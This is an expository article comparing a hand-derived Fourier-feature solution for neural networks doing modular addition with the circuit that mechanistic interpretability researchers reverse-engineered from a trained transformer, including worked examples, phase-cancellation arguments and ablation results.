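# Fourier features in networks that learn modular arithmetic: derived solutions compared with reverse-engineered circuits

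## What is modular addition, and how can waves compute it?

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed whole number p, called the modulus. It takes two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p−1, and returns the remainder when a+b is divided by p. Clock arithmetic uses p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With p = 23, adding 17 and 9 gives 26, which leaves a remainder of 3.

A programmer can write modular addition in one line of code. Researchers still train small neural networks on it because the task is simple enough that they can hope to account for every weight, and because the networks learn to represent the numbers as waves. Two explanations appeared in January 2023. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down formulas for a set of weights and showed by calculation that they solve the task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures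 for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a trained network and described the computation inside it. Both explanations rest on the same few facts about networks and waves.

### The network and its training

The whole task fits in a table with p rows and p columns, one cell for each pair (a, b). The table has 529 cells for p = 23 and 12,769 for p = 113, the modulus in the main experiment of Nanda and colleagues. A network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in the number's own position and 0 everywhere else. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) gives the example of 1 + 2 = 0 modulo 3, where the input is 0 1 0 followed by 0 0 1 and the target answer is 1 0 0.

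This encoding contains no information about how the numbers are related, such as 4 being next to 5, so the network starts with p unrelated symbols and can learn only from the cells of the table. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Grokking* that, for prime p, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo p is the same task as addition modulo p−1 with the symbols renamed, so a network given this encoding cannot tell the two apart.

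One hidden layer is enough for the job. Each hidden unit m has one weight for every possible value of a and one for every possible value of b. Because the inputs are one-hot, multiplying them by these weights simply looks up two of them, u_m(a) and v_m(b). The unit adds the pair and passes the total through an activation function σ, usually a nonlinear one. In this literature σ is mostly either squaring or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit then adds to the score of every candidate answer c, in proportion to an output weight o_m(c):

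logit(c) = sum over all units m of o_m(c) · σ(u_m(a) + v_m(b))

These scores are called logits, and the network predicts the candidate with the highest logit. The margin is the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong one. Each hidden unit is described by three lists of p numbers, u_m, v_m and o_m, so explaining the network means explaining those lists. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simplifies further by using one list for both inputs. The network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and has an attention layer between the lookup and the hidden units.

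Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that raise the correct logit relative to the others. Researchers usually train on part of the table and test on the rest. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, Gromov on about half in his main runs, and He and colleagues on 75% when they wanted a test set. For most of their analysis, He and colleagues trained on the complete table, which gives cleaner weights but leaves no pairs for testing generalisation.

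A network that has only memorised its training cells should fail on the held-back ones, except where symmetry helps. If both inputs share their weights, the logits for (a, b) and (b, a) are identical, so a network that has memorised one cell also gets its mirror image right. In the run that He and colleagues describe, memorisation plus this symmetry already brought test accuracy to around 70%.

Many runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if training on the examples keeps increasing its size.

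Grokking is a network's delayed jump to correct answers on unseen examples, after it has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues discovered and named it. In their headline run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. It came close to perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 steps, but took close to a million on the other half. They left weight decay out of that run to show how long the delay can get; in other runs, they found weight decay especially effective at improving generalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises the usual account today, in which the part of the network that generalises grows gradually during the plateau, well before test accuracy rises.

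### Waves over the numbers 0 to p−1

A Fourier feature is a wave that completes a whole number of cycles over the numbers 0 to p−1. It has the form cos(w_k x + φ), where w_k = 2πk/p. The frequency k is the number of cycles, and the phase φ is an angle that shifts the wave sideways. A sine is a cosine with a shifted phase. Since the wave completes a whole number of cycles in p steps, it has the same value at x = p as at x = 0 and wraps around at the same point as addition modulo p.

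Only the values at whole numbers matter, and frequencies k and p−k give the same cosine at those points. For odd p, this leaves (p−1)/2 distinct nonzero frequencies, which is 3 for p = 7, 11 for p = 23, and 56 for p = 113.

A cosine and a sine of the same frequency place each number x on a circle, at the point (cos(w_k x), sin(w_k x)). With p = 7 and k = 1, the numbers go round the circle in their usual order. With k = 2, each step of 1 covers two sevenths of the circle, so the order becomes 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. In both cases, adding b to any number rotates its point by the angle w_k b. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes addition in these coordinates as composing phases. Power and colleagues found a hint of such circles in 2022, when they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. The numbers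 formed a circular arrangement once each was joined to the number 8 further on.

The discrete Fourier transform finds waves in a list of weights. For odd p, it rewrites any list of p numbers as a constant plus one wave for each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies, each wave with its own height and phase. The constant and the (p−1)/2 pairs of height and phase make p numbers, as many as the original list had. Two quantities measure how much of frequency k a list g contains. The first is the sum of g(x) cos(w_k x) over all entries, multiplied by 2/p, and the second is the same with sin(w_k x) in place of cos(w_k x). The height of the wave is the square root of the sum of their squares.

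The transform can write any list of numbers as a sum of waves, even a random list. Writing a network's weights this way is therefore a discovery only when a single frequency, or a handful, accounts for nearly the whole list.

A chapter in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses why describing numbers as waves should help with addition. The p × p addition table looks like something to memorise when it is written out cell by cell. In terms of waves, adding c to a number multiplies each complex wave (the cosine and sine of one frequency taken together) by a fixed factor, and the same few waves can be used to compute every cell.

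### The sum that singles out the right answer

Take one cosine of each frequency, all with phase zero, and add them at a whole number s:

C(s) = cos(w_1 s) + cos(w_2 s) + … + cos(w_K s), with K = (p−1)/2

If s is a multiple of p, every cosine equals 1 and C(s) = (p−1)/2. For any other s, C(s) = −1/2.

To see why, let k run over all the values 0 to p−1 and place a point on the unit circle at each angle w_k s. When s is not a multiple of p, these points spread evenly round the circle (some may coincide if p is not prime), so they balance, and their cosines add up to zero. The term k = 0 contributes 1, which leaves −1 for the remaining p−1 terms. Frequencies k and p−k contribute equally, so half of those terms, the ones in C(s), add up to −1/2. For p = 7 the numbers are small enough to check by hand:

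| s (mod 7) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | C(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 6 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 2 or 5 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

The same three values return in each of the lower rows, in a different order.

Now let the logit of candidate c be C(s), with s = a+b−c. Among the candidates from 0 to p−1, only the correct answer makes s a multiple of p. With a = 5 and b = 4 modulo 7, the candidate c = 2 gives s = 7 and a logit of 3, while the other six candidates all get −0.5. The margin is 3.5, and for general p it is p/2. A network with logits of this form answers every cell of the table correctly, including cells that were not in its training set.

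The computation does not strictly require all the frequencies. For prime p, a single term cos(w_k(a+b−c)) reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct c. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) puts this fact at the centre of its account. But with a single frequency, the correct answer's margin over the best wrong answer is small. With p = 7, one frequency gives a margin of 0.38, two give 1.60 and all three give 3.50. The margin per frequency also rises, from 0.38 to 0.80 to 1.17, because the waves partly cancel at the wrong answers. The single-frequency margin shrinks as p grows, and at p = 113 the best wrong answer scores 0.9985 against 1 for the correct one. A network could compensate by scaling up its weights, but weight decay penalises large weights.

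### Why the network needs a nonlinear step

All this presupposes a wave in a+b, and the first layer supplies only waves in a and waves in b. Getting the candidate c into the formula is the easy part. The identity

cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b)) · cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) · sin(w_k c)

splits the logit into two waves in a+b and two factors that depend on c alone. Those factors can sit in the output weights as fixed numbers. The whole difficulty lies in producing cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)).

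A network with a linear activation function cannot compute modular addition, whatever its weights. The logit for each answer c would be a function of a plus a function of b, say f_c(a) + g_c(b). If we add up the correct answer's logit over all p² input pairs (a, b), and do the same for the answer one higher, each f_c(a) and each g_c(b) appears exactly once in each total. The totals are therefore equal, so the correct answer cannot have the higher logit for every pair. An experiment by He and colleagues is consistent with this argument. When they replaced the activation function in a trained ReLU network for p = 23 with a straight line, accuracy fell from 100% to 4.1%, about the rate of random guessing among 23 answers. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with squaring or the absolute value.

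What the network needs is multiplication, as another standard identity makes plain. To get the cosine of two angles added together, multiply their cosines, multiply their sines, and subtract the second product from the first. Here the angles are w_k a and w_k b, so each product has one factor from a and one from b. Squaring a sum is a cheap way to get such products, because (x + y)² contains the term 2xy. Applied to two cosines of the same frequency, it gives

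(cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b))² = 1 + ½cos(2w_k a) + ½cos(2w_k b) + cos(w_k(a+b)) + cos(w_k(a−b))

The expansion includes the wave in a+b, but also unwanted terms. For p = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4, the left side is 1.26, of which the wave in a+b contributes −0.22. The constant is a problem because the output weights that multiply it are waves in c. With all phases zero and every frequency in use, it raises the logit of candidate 0 regardless of a and b. The waves in 2a, 2b and a−b can also raise the logits of wrong answers. Any working solution has to cancel all these unwanted terms or keep them too small to change which candidate has the highest logit. ReLU adds another difficulty because it does not square its input.

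### Derivation and dissection

Gromov chooses formulas for the lists u_m, v_m and o_m, calculates the logits, and shows that the correct answer has the largest one. The result is called a derived solution because it comes from calculation, without training. It holds for every modulus and input that the calculation covers. The derivation shows that good weights exist, but Gromov had to settle by experiment whether gradient descent finds them.

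Dissection, the approach of Nanda and colleagues, instead starts with a trained network and works back to a description of what it computes, called a reverse-engineered circuit. The investigator looks for regularities in the weights and activations, proposes an algorithm, and tests it by altering parts of the network to see whether performance changes as it should if the algorithm is right. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Its results are about real trained networks, but only those someone has examined, and the description usually only approximates what the weights do.

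Edelman and colleagues separate two questions, which algorithm a trained network implements and why it implements that one. Reverse engineering the network helps answer the first. The second requires a mathematical theory of training, and here interpretability and theory have influenced each other. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and the mathematical theory of training to physics, and they list Fourier features in algebraic tasks among the interpretability findings that prompted theoretical work. The two explanations of 2023 were also not completely independent, since Gromov cites an earlier blog post arguing that the addition algorithm of a one-layer transformer can be reverse-engineered.

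Comparing a derived solution with a reverse-engineered circuit requires checking how each combines its waves, because two networks can use the same cosines in different ways. The formulas specify whether each hidden unit has a single frequency, how the phase of its output list depends on the phases of its input lists, and how many frequencies occur. A trained network may not match them on these points. Another point to compare is whether a logit depends only on a+b−c or also on the distance a−b, which can be determined for both the circuit and the formulas. The two can disagree without either being wrong, since a one-layer transformer with ReLU units and strong weight decay differs from a plain network with squared units. Some of the differences may come from the architecture, the activation function or the training.

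## What weights solve modular addition when they are derived by hand?

Gromov starts from a plain network with one hidden layer. Each of its N hidden units squares its total, and the network has no biases, the constants that many networks add to each unit's total. The modulus p can be any whole number, prime or not. The network has 3Np weights, and three formulas fix them all. A hidden unit with frequency k has these lists:

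u(a) = cos(w_k a + φ1)

v(b) = cos(w_k b + φ2)

o(c) = cos(w_k c + φ3)

Each unit's lists share one frequency but have separate phases. For every unit, Gromov draws φ1 and φ2 at random, each uniformly from the full circle, and calculates φ3 from them by a rule derived below. Unit 1 has frequency 1, unit 2 has frequency 2, and so on past p, so a wide network repeats the whole set of frequencies many times. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, write the same solution with the units in shuffled order, which does not change a sum over units.

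Apart from constant factors, each logit is the average of the N units' contributions. With a plain sum, the logits would grow with the width of the network.

### Nine waves from one hidden unit

For an input (a, b), the unit adds cos(w_k a + φ1) to cos(w_k b + φ2) and squares the result. The expansion is the one given earlier, now with phases: a constant, a wave in 2a, a wave in 2b, a wave in a+b and a wave in a−b. The output weight cos(w_k c + φ3) then multiplies each of these terms. The product of two cosines is the sum of two new cosines at half the height, one for the sum of the angles and one for their difference, so each of the four waves splits in two. The constant becomes a wave in c alone. The unit therefore contributes nine waves to the logit of candidate c:

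| Wave in | Height | Phase | Phase if φ3 = φ1 + φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a+b−c | ½ | φ1 + φ2 − φ3 | 0 |
| a+b+c | ½ | φ1 + φ2 + φ3 | 2φ1 + 2φ2 |
| a−b−c | ½ | φ1 − φ2 − φ3 | −2φ2 |
| a−b+c | ½ | φ1 − φ2 + φ3 | 2φ1 |
| 2a−c | ¼ | 2φ1 − φ3 | φ1 − φ2 |
| 2a+c | ¼ | 2φ1 + φ3 | 3φ1 + φ2 |
| 2b−c | ¼ | 2φ2 − φ3 | φ2 − φ1 |
| 2b+c | ¼ | 2φ2 + φ3 | φ1 + 3φ2 |
| c | 1 | φ3 | φ1 + φ2 |

Only the wave in a+b−c helps identify the answer, but the wave in c alone, which depends on neither input, has twice its amplitude. A single unit therefore predicts the answer poorly, whatever its phases.

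Many of the extra waves come from using real weights. Gromov also gives a version with complex weights, which replaces each cosine with a complex wave such as e^{i(w_k a + φ1)}. Squaring then produces only the waves in 2a, 2b and a+b, and the output weights do not split them, so each unit contributes three waves instead of the real version's nine. The rule for φ3 is the same in both versions.

### The phase condition

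The phases must satisfy φ1 + φ2 = φ3. This makes the phase of the wave in a+b−c zero in every unit, although φ1 and φ2 differ from unit to unit. At the right answer, a+b−c is a multiple of p, so this wave is at its peak and every unit adds exactly ½. The waves add up because they are in phase, which is called constructive interference.

The other eight waves keep a leftover phase that depends on φ1, φ2 or both. Because these phases are random, each unwanted wave is as likely to lower a logit as to raise it in any given unit, so destructive interference brings its average over many units close to zero. If φ3 were also random, all nine waves would cancel and every logit would be close to zero.

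Random phases remove the unwanted waves, and a separate cancellation across frequencies keeps the scores of wrong answers low. At a wrong c, the wave in a+b−c still has phase zero in every unit, but its value now depends on the frequency, and the values at different frequencies cancel one another as in the sum C(s) above. In Gromov's formula the wanted waves sum to exactly zero at a wrong answer, whereas C(s) is −½, because his count of frequencies includes the multiples of p. Units with those frequencies have constant lists and add the same amount to every candidate, so they don't change the prediction.

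The phase condition also determines which operation the network carries out. If φ3 were φ1 − φ2, the phases would cancel in the a−b−c wave instead, and the network would subtract using the same cosines. Small phase errors do little harm because the cosine is flat near its peak. If φ1 + φ2 differs from φ3 by 20 degrees in a unit, that unit still contributes 94% of the intended height at the right answer.

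The inputs' separate phases also matter. If the two inputs share one list of phases, as in the networks of He and colleagues, then φ1 equals φ2, and the waves in 2a−c and 2b−c also have a leftover phase of zero. Each adds up to half the height of the wanted wave, so the candidates 2a and 2b get higher logits than the other wrong answers, though the right answer still gets the highest. He and colleagues call the resulting output a flawed indicator function; a perfect one would be 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others.

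### Why the solution improves with width

Gromov's solution is approximate because the average of finitely many random waves is small but rarely zero. Within one unit, the eight unwanted waves together have a typical size (root mean square) of about 1. Averaging over N units with independent phases reduces this to about 1/√N, while the wanted wave stays at ½ for the right answer. The remaining noise is about 0.1 with 100 units, 0.045 with 500 and 0.01 with 10,000.

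For a perfect score with p = 97, the correct answer must have a larger output than each of 96 wrong answers on all 9,409 inputs. That makes about 900,000 comparisons, and a rare large fluctuation in any one of them can produce an error, even with noise of 0.1 against a signal of 0.5. Accuracy therefore rises with width, and reaches 100% once the noise is too small to reverse any comparison. Gromov confirmed the rise by putting the derived weights into networks of different widths. He gives no formula for the width that guarantees a perfect score, saying only that the unwanted sums are much smaller than N for any appreciable N.

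As the network gets wider, accuracy stops improving once it reaches 100%, but the loss keeps falling towards zero. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest. Gromov's loss is the mean squared error between the logits and a target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest, so any remaining noise in the logits adds to it.

The leftovers are visible in Gromov's plots for p = 97. He calculated the logit of candidate 6 for every input and took its Fourier transform. The strong peaks belong to a+b = 6 modulo 97, as expected, but weak ones also appear for 2a = 6, 2b = 6 and a−b = 6. The weak peaks correspond to the waves in 2a−c, 2b−c and a−b−c in the table.

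Widening the network repeats the same waves at new phases without adding new features. For p = 97 there are only 48 distinct nonzero frequencies, so a network of 500 units has about ten units for each, and a network of 1,000 has about twenty. Gromov describes this as redundancy, in which the copies only improve the cancellation. The weights do not become independent as the network grows, because their frequency and the phase condition still tie together the lists within each unit.

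The network needs more redundancy when more waves have to cancel. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the derivation to sums of more than two numbers. To add S numbers, each hidden unit raises its total to the power S, so the number of unwanted waves grows exponentially with S. In tests with p = 23, the width needed for full accuracy also appeared to grow exponentially.

### An exact solution with 27 hidden units

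Random phases are convenient, but evenly spaced phases can cancel the unwanted waves exactly. If φ1 and φ2 each independently take the values 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and φ3 = φ1 + φ2, the nine combinations give nine hidden units for each frequency.

The cancellation works because three cosines whose phases are 120 degrees apart add up to zero, whatever angle they start from. As φ1 steps through its three values, a wave with leftover phase 2φ1 takes phases of 0, 240 and 480 degrees. Since 480 degrees is equivalent to 120, the three copies cancel. The same happens when the leftover phase is any other integer multiple of φ1, unless the multiplier is divisible by 3. In that case the phases differ by full turns, so the three copies are identical and don't cancel.

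Now go down the last column of the table. Every unwanted wave has a leftover phase that contains φ1 or φ2 once or twice, with either sign. Two of them also contain a troublesome multiple of 3, but in 3φ1 + φ2 the part 3φ1 is always a whole number of turns, and φ2 still steps through three evenly spaced values. The wave cancels, and so does the one with φ1 + 3φ2. All eight unwanted waves vanish, and the nine units of frequency k add up to

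4.5 · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

Two settings per phase, 0 and 180 degrees, would not have been enough. Doubling 180 degrees gives a full turn, so the waves with leftover phases 2φ1, −2φ2 and 2φ1 + 2φ2 would not have cancelled.

For p = 7 there are three frequencies and hence 27 hidden units. Take the earlier example, a = 5 and b = 4, whose right answer is 2. The nine units with k = 1 make these contributions to the logit of candidate 2:

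| | φ2 = 0° | φ2 = 120° | φ2 = 240° |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 = 0° | −0.281 | −0.267 | 0.021 |
| φ1 = 120° | −0.002 | 3.034 | −0.236 |
| φ1 = 240° | 2.551 | −0.002 | −0.318 |

The total is 4.5, or ½ per unit, which is exactly the height of the wanted wave. Two of the nine units together contribute more than 4.5, while the other seven contribute almost nothing or lower the right answer's score. On another input, different units would contribute the most. It would be hard to tell from any one of these units that the network always answers correctly.

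The units with k = 2 and those with k = 3 also add 4.5 per group to candidate 2's logit, bringing it to 13.5. Every wrong candidate's logit is 4.5 times the −½ in the earlier table for C(s), or −2.25. Dividing by nine gives the average contribution per unit, summed over the frequencies, which is 1.5 for the right answer and −0.25 for every other, a margin of 1.75.

The cancellation does not depend on a, b, c or p. The same logits therefore appear in all 49 cells of the table, and 9(p−1)/2 units are enough for any odd modulus p, or 504 units for p = 113. He and colleagues found that the phases in their trained networks are also spread almost evenly within each frequency, more like this grid than like random draws.

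### Smaller solutions

Nine units per frequency is not the minimum. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, give an exact network with eight. They first write cos(w_k(a+b−c)) as a sum of four products, each with one factor from a, one from b and one from c. If x, y and z are the three factors of such a product, two squared units can compute it:

(x + y)² · z + (x − y)² · (−z) = 4xyz

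The squares of x and y appear in both units with opposite signs, so they cancel. Each of the four products uses two units, which makes eight units per frequency, or 24 in total for p = 7. All of these units satisfy the phase condition, and Morwani and colleagues describe their network as a special case of Gromov's scheme.

Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, reduces the number of units per frequency to six. He uses algebra to construct small groups of units that each remove some of the unwanted terms, then combines the groups to remove them all. In terms of phases, φ1 takes the values 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and φ2 either equals φ1 or differs from it by 180 degrees. The opposite pairs cancel the waves in 2a−c, 2a+c, 2b−c, 2b+c and c, and the three-way spacing cancels the remaining three. The total is 18 units for p = 7 and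 336 for p = 113.

Tian uses still fewer units by having the units of one frequency correct an error left by the others. Four units per frequency can cancel every unwanted term except the wave in c alone. Because that wave does not depend on the inputs, the units of one other frequency can remove it if their output lists contain a suitable correction. With six units for that frequency and four for each of the rest, the network needs 2p units, or 14 for p = 7, but some output lists are no longer single pure waves.

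Even with pure waves, infinitely many exact solutions exist, because shifting φ1 and φ3 by the same angle in all units of one frequency preserves every cancellation. The number of frequencies can also vary. One frequency is enough for prime p, so six units would solve the task for any prime modulus in exact arithmetic, though the margin would be tiny for large p.

### What the derivation proves

The exact constructions prove that a network of squared units can add modulo p without error. Gromov's random phases give a weaker guarantee, because the logits only approach the exact ones as the width grows, and whether a particular finite network is perfect depends on its phases. He also found that the weights reach full accuracy with other activation functions, including ReLU, at greater width, but he did not prove this. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) still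 treats the cosine weights and the phase condition as the known solution for squared units only, though it finds that trained ReLU networks come close to it.

Weights that are not waves can also solve modular addition. Morwani and colleagues describe a network of squared units that stores the addition table cell by cell, with two units for each pair of numbers (a, b). Both units give the stored a a weight of 1, but the first gives the stored b a weight of 1 and the second gives it −1. Their output weights on the stored answer are ¼ and −¼, respectively. When both inputs match the stored pair, the units contribute (1 + 1)²/4 − (1 − 1)²/4 = 1. When only one input matches, both squares are 1 and the contributions cancel. The network needs 2p² units, which is 98 for p = 7 and 25,538 for p = 113, and it would work equally well for a table filled with random answers.

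Tian gives a version with one unit per cell of the addition table, which works because partial matches don't change which answer scores highest. In its simplest form, each unit has weights of 1 for its two stored numbers and 0 elsewhere. The unit that matches both inputs adds 2² = 4 to the right answer. The units that match only a add 1 to each wrong answer, and so do those that match only b, so each wrong answer gets a total of 2.

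These lookup networks also score 100% on the complete table, but their lists do not look like waves. A one-hot list contains all the nonzero frequencies at equal height. Correct outputs are therefore not enough to identify which kind of weights a network has, and the formulas alone do not determine which kind training will produce. Testing on held-out cells narrows the possibilities, because a network cannot get them all right by memorising the training cells.

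Even a network that passes this test may have learned a regularity other than waves. In Gromov's experiments, however, training produced periodic weights that approximately satisfy the phase condition. In a small run by Tian with p = 7, a network that started with 20 hidden units ended with exactly six units for each frequency.

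## What was found when a trained transformer was taken apart?

Much of the analysis by Nanda and colleagues was public before Gromov's derivation. Nanda and Lieberum posted an early version online in August 2022 as *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. The January 2023 paper is a heavy revision of that post.

### The network

A transformer works on a sequence of symbols called tokens. Here the sequence has three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. The network handles them in four stages:

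- The embedding is a table that assigns each token a list of 128 numbers, its vector. The network adds another learned vector that marks the token's position.
- The attention layer moves information from a and b to the equals sign. It has four heads. Each head takes a weighted average of the vectors at the three positions, with weights that depend on the tokens, and adds a transformed copy of that average to the vector at the equals sign.
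- A layer of 512 ReLU units processes the result.
- The unembedding is a matrix that turns the outcome into 113 logits, one for each candidate answer.

Nanda and colleagues trained this network on 30% of the pairs for p = 113, or about 3,800 pairs. They used AdamW, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay, with a high decay of 1. They trained for 40,000 steps and used all the training pairs in each step. The network fitted those pairs early on and reached nearly 100% accuracy on the others after about 10,000 steps.

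The loss function converts the logits into probabilities and takes the negative natural logarithm of the right answer's probability. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73. The trained network's test loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 for the right answer.

Two observations made the network easier to analyse. At the equals sign, less than half a percent of the attention goes to the equals sign itself, so each head in effect divides its attention between a and b. Nanda and colleagues also cut the bypass that carries the attention layer's output around the hidden units, straight to the unembedding. Accuracy did not change and the loss stayed below 10⁻⁶. When they removed the attention heads, the loss rose to 24.3.

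If we ignore the bypass, we can multiply the two matrices after the hidden units into one. The combined matrix has a column of 113 numbers for each hidden unit, which corresponds to the output list o_m(c) of the plain network. From the hidden units onward, the transformer therefore has the same form as Gromov's network, with ReLU instead of squaring. The totals that enter the hidden units are different, because attention can combine a with b before the hidden layer.

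### The proposed algorithm

Nanda and colleagues describe the network's computation in four steps:

1. For a few frequencies k, the embedding supplies cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b).
2. The attention layer and the hidden units multiply these waves and combine the products into waves in a+b. With x = w_k a and y = w_k b, the identities are:

   cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

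   sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

3. The output weights multiply these two waves by cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) and add the results, which gives cos(w_k(a+b−c)).
4. The logit of c is the sum of these terms over the chosen frequencies, each with its own height α_k.

They named this procedure Fourier multiplication, and later work calls it the clock algorithm.

Step 4 widens the small margin that a single frequency gives. At frequency 14, a candidate 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998 against 1, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113 and the wave has almost returned to its peak. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. If the waves at this network's five frequencies had equal height, that candidate would score about 1.4 in total, against 5 for the right answer.

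### Waves throughout the network

The first evidence came from Fourier transforms of the network's parts. The trained embedding contained only six of the 56 frequencies to any significant degree, whereas a table of random numbers would contain all 56 in similar amounts. Five of the six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) also mattered in the later layers, and Nanda and colleagues call them the key frequencies.

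The attention weights and the outputs of the hidden units were periodic too. For example, one head's attention to a varied with frequency 35, and one hidden unit's output varied with frequency 42. The researchers analyzed the logits with a two-dimensional transform, which writes a table over all pairs (a, b) as a sum of products, each of one wave in a and one wave in b. Only 20 of the 12,769 components were large. These were the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five key frequencies, which are the products that step 2 requires.

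Periodicity on this scale is very unlikely to arise by chance, but it does not by itself identify the algorithm.

### From the hidden units to the logits

The second line of evidence tests steps 3 and 4. The network's 113 logits depend almost entirely on ten weighted sums of the hidden units' outputs, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each key frequency, although they could in general depend on 113 different sums. The combined output matrix therefore has a rank of about 10. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size, with both measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries.

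Nanda and colleagues then calculated these ten sums for every input pair. In the sum that feeds the cosine of frequency 14, the coefficient is 44.6 for the product of the two cosines and −43.6 for the product of the two sines, and the other terms are smaller. The identity in step 2 requires these two coefficients to have equal size and opposite signs. If their sizes differ, the sum also contains a wave in a−b whose height is half the difference. Here that height is 0.5, compared with 44.1 for the wave in a+b. The largest mismatch among the key frequencies is at frequency 52, where the wave in a−b has height 2.5 and the wave in a+b has height 63. A single wave in a+b accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of each sum's variance across input pairs.

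The formula for the logits has only five adjustable numbers, the heights α_k. Once fitted, it explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits (113 candidates for each of 12,769 pairs). When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with the fitted ones, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The unexplained 5% could still include some dependence on a−b, which is where the clock algorithm differs from its later rival.

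### Where the multiplication happens

The third line of evidence concerns step 2. One place where the network multiplies is the attention layer. Let A be the weight that a head gives to a, so that b receives 1−A. In all four heads, A is close to ½ + f(a) − f(b), where f is a wave of a single frequency. This form explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in A. If v(a) and v(b) are the transformed vectors that the head averages, its output is

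A · v(a) + (1−A) · v(b) = ½(v(a) + v(b)) + (f(a) − f(b)) · (v(a) − v(b))

Multiplying out the last term gives products such as f(a) · v(b), with one factor from each input. If v consists of waves at the same frequency as f, these are the kind of products the identities need.

Two heads work like this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two heads both attend with frequency 42, but their waves f have opposite signs and their vectors v are almost the same. When the network adds these two heads, the product terms cancel, leaving v(a) + v(b), which contains all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this pair only makes the waves larger, to compensate for weight decay keeping the embedding small.

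The formula for A is surprisingly simple, given that attention weights are normally an S-shaped function of the tokens' scores. A straight line approximates this curve well over the range the network uses. Replacing the curve with the line slightly lowered the loss, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

Since attention produces matching products only for frequencies 35 and 52, the products for 14, 41 and 42 must come from the ReLU units. Nanda and colleagues fitted each unit's output with a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one key frequency. It has a constant, waves in a and in b, and their four products. The formula explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 units (84.6%).

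The output weights of these 433 units are grouped by frequency in the same way. For example, the 44 units with frequency 14 have output lists made up almost entirely of waves of that frequency. Each unit in Gromov's derived solution also has the same frequency in its input and output lists.

### Removing parts of the network

For their fourth line of evidence, Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the computation and measured the loss again. These ablations tested whether the network depends on the fitted parts, which a good fit alone does not prove.

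| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 units' outputs with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only waves in a+b at the key frequencies in the units' outputs | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten key weighted sums of the units | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten key weighted sums | 5.27 |

To test whether the waves helped produce the answer or were only a by-product, Nanda and colleagues removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits in turn. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm.

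The network might also have relied on a memorised table. Such a table would be spread over all the frequencies, like the one-hot lists of the lookup networks, so deleting everything outside the key frequencies would destroy most of it. That deletion lowered the loss by 70%, so the network did not depend on a table, even if traces of one remained.

When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real outputs of the 433 hidden units with the fitted formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change, which suggests that the formulas missed nothing essential in those units. The loss fell by 77% when they kept only the waves in a+b, so the waves in a or b alone and in a−b do not improve the output.

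The last row of the table rules out a backup mechanism elsewhere in the hidden layer. Without the ten key sums, the loss is 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly, so the rest of the layer tends to favour wrong answers.

Remnants of memorisation may explain why deleting parts of the trained network improves it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies the same type of transformer, describes these remnants as noise that hampers the general algorithm during training. The improvements are tiny in absolute terms. A 70% reduction in a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ changes the right answer's probability only in the seventh decimal place. The deletions are therefore good evidence that the deleted parts are unnecessary, but little evidence of how harmful they were.

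### Other training runs

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each network used three or four key frequencies, but not the same ones. For example, one used 40, 44 and 53, and another 17, 32, 42 and 51. In all four, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to 6.5 or higher, and removing all other frequencies lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

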